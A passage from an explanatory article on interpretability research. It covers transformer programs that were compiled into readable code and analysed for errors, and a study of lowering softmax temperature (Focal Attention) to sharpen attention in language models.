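Lee and colleagues also found that accuracy per token had made some programs look better than they were. In listing symbols from most to least frequent, the best program got 82.89% of tokens right but only 16.45% of complete answers. For addition, the figures were 75.12% and 2.73%.

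An attention head can select the right tokens even when the program's answer is wrong, as one error in the frequency task shows. For the input 1, 3, 4, 3, 4, 4, 4, the program should have returned 4, 3, 1 but returned 4, 4, 1. One head selected all four 4s and counted them. Without this count, 3 would have scored slightly higher than 4 for second place, at 15.89 against 15.80. The count lowered the score of 3 by 8.58 but that of 4 by only 1.45, so the program returned 4 again. A heat map of this head would have highlighted the right tokens without revealing the mistake.

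Access to the code made it possible to find this cause and, in another case, to fix a program for counting symbols. That program had passed every sampled test, but it gave the wrong answer for seven copies of the same symbol because its output layer had no label for seven. After Lee and colleagues added training examples with larger counts, five retrained models were correct on all 335,922 possible inputs of up to seven symbols.

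Readable code can still be hard to understand. Lee and colleagues analysed two frequency-ranking programs, each with 96 learned components and more than 2,000 lines. They could explain particular errors but did not work out the full algorithm of either program.

Attempts to improve the training method have had mixed results. When Lee and colleagues implemented several changes from Adaptive Transformer Programs, a 2025 extension of the method, average accuracy per token on the frequency task fell from 81.8% to 65.0%. Raising and lowering the temperature in cycles reduced it to 55.4%, although that test may also have changed the training data.

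### A lower temperature without noise

Ram, Xia and Soatto (2025), in *Learning to Focus*, tested the simpler option of lowering the softmax temperature in a language model without adding noise. Their method, Focal Attention, multiplies the usual temperature of √d by a factor t:

softmax(q·k / (t√d))

Every tested value of t from 0.3 to 0.6 gave a model with 2.7 billion parameters better average accuracy on language tasks than the standard t = 1, and 0.4 was best. For the same scores, lowering t from 1 to 0.4 turns a 10-to-1 ratio between two weights into about 316 to 1, but no weight becomes exactly zero.

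In a second version, each layer learns its own temperature from its input. Ram and colleagues limited this temperature because performance suffered if it drifted too far. The best lower limit was 5, or 0.44 times the standard temperature of 11.31, which is close to the best fixed setting.

Models trained on 315 billion tokens had an average accuracy of 55.8% with the standard temperature, 58.0% with t = 0.4 and 56.7% with a learned temperature. Focal Attention matched the accuracy of standard models with up to 42% fewer parameters or 33% less training data. Its advantage was larger on tasks with long inputs, as we might expect, because ordinary attention flattens as inputs get longer. Lowering the temperature of an already trained model and briefly continuing its training helped much less, raising average accuracy from 55.4% to 55.9%.

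The fixed temperature may have mattered so much because these models normalise their queries and keys. A network can often cancel a fixed temperature by rescaling its scores, but normalisation controls the length of the vectors and may make such rescaling harder. The lower temperature may also have changed the course of training, as it can in other networks.

Ram and colleagues show one plot in which Focal Attention moves weight from irrelevant to relevant tokens, but they didn't measure interpretability or test whether the highlighted tokens had more influence on the output. Measuring circuits in their standard and low-temperature models would directly test whether sharper attention makes a language model easier to explain without gates, noise or a penalty.
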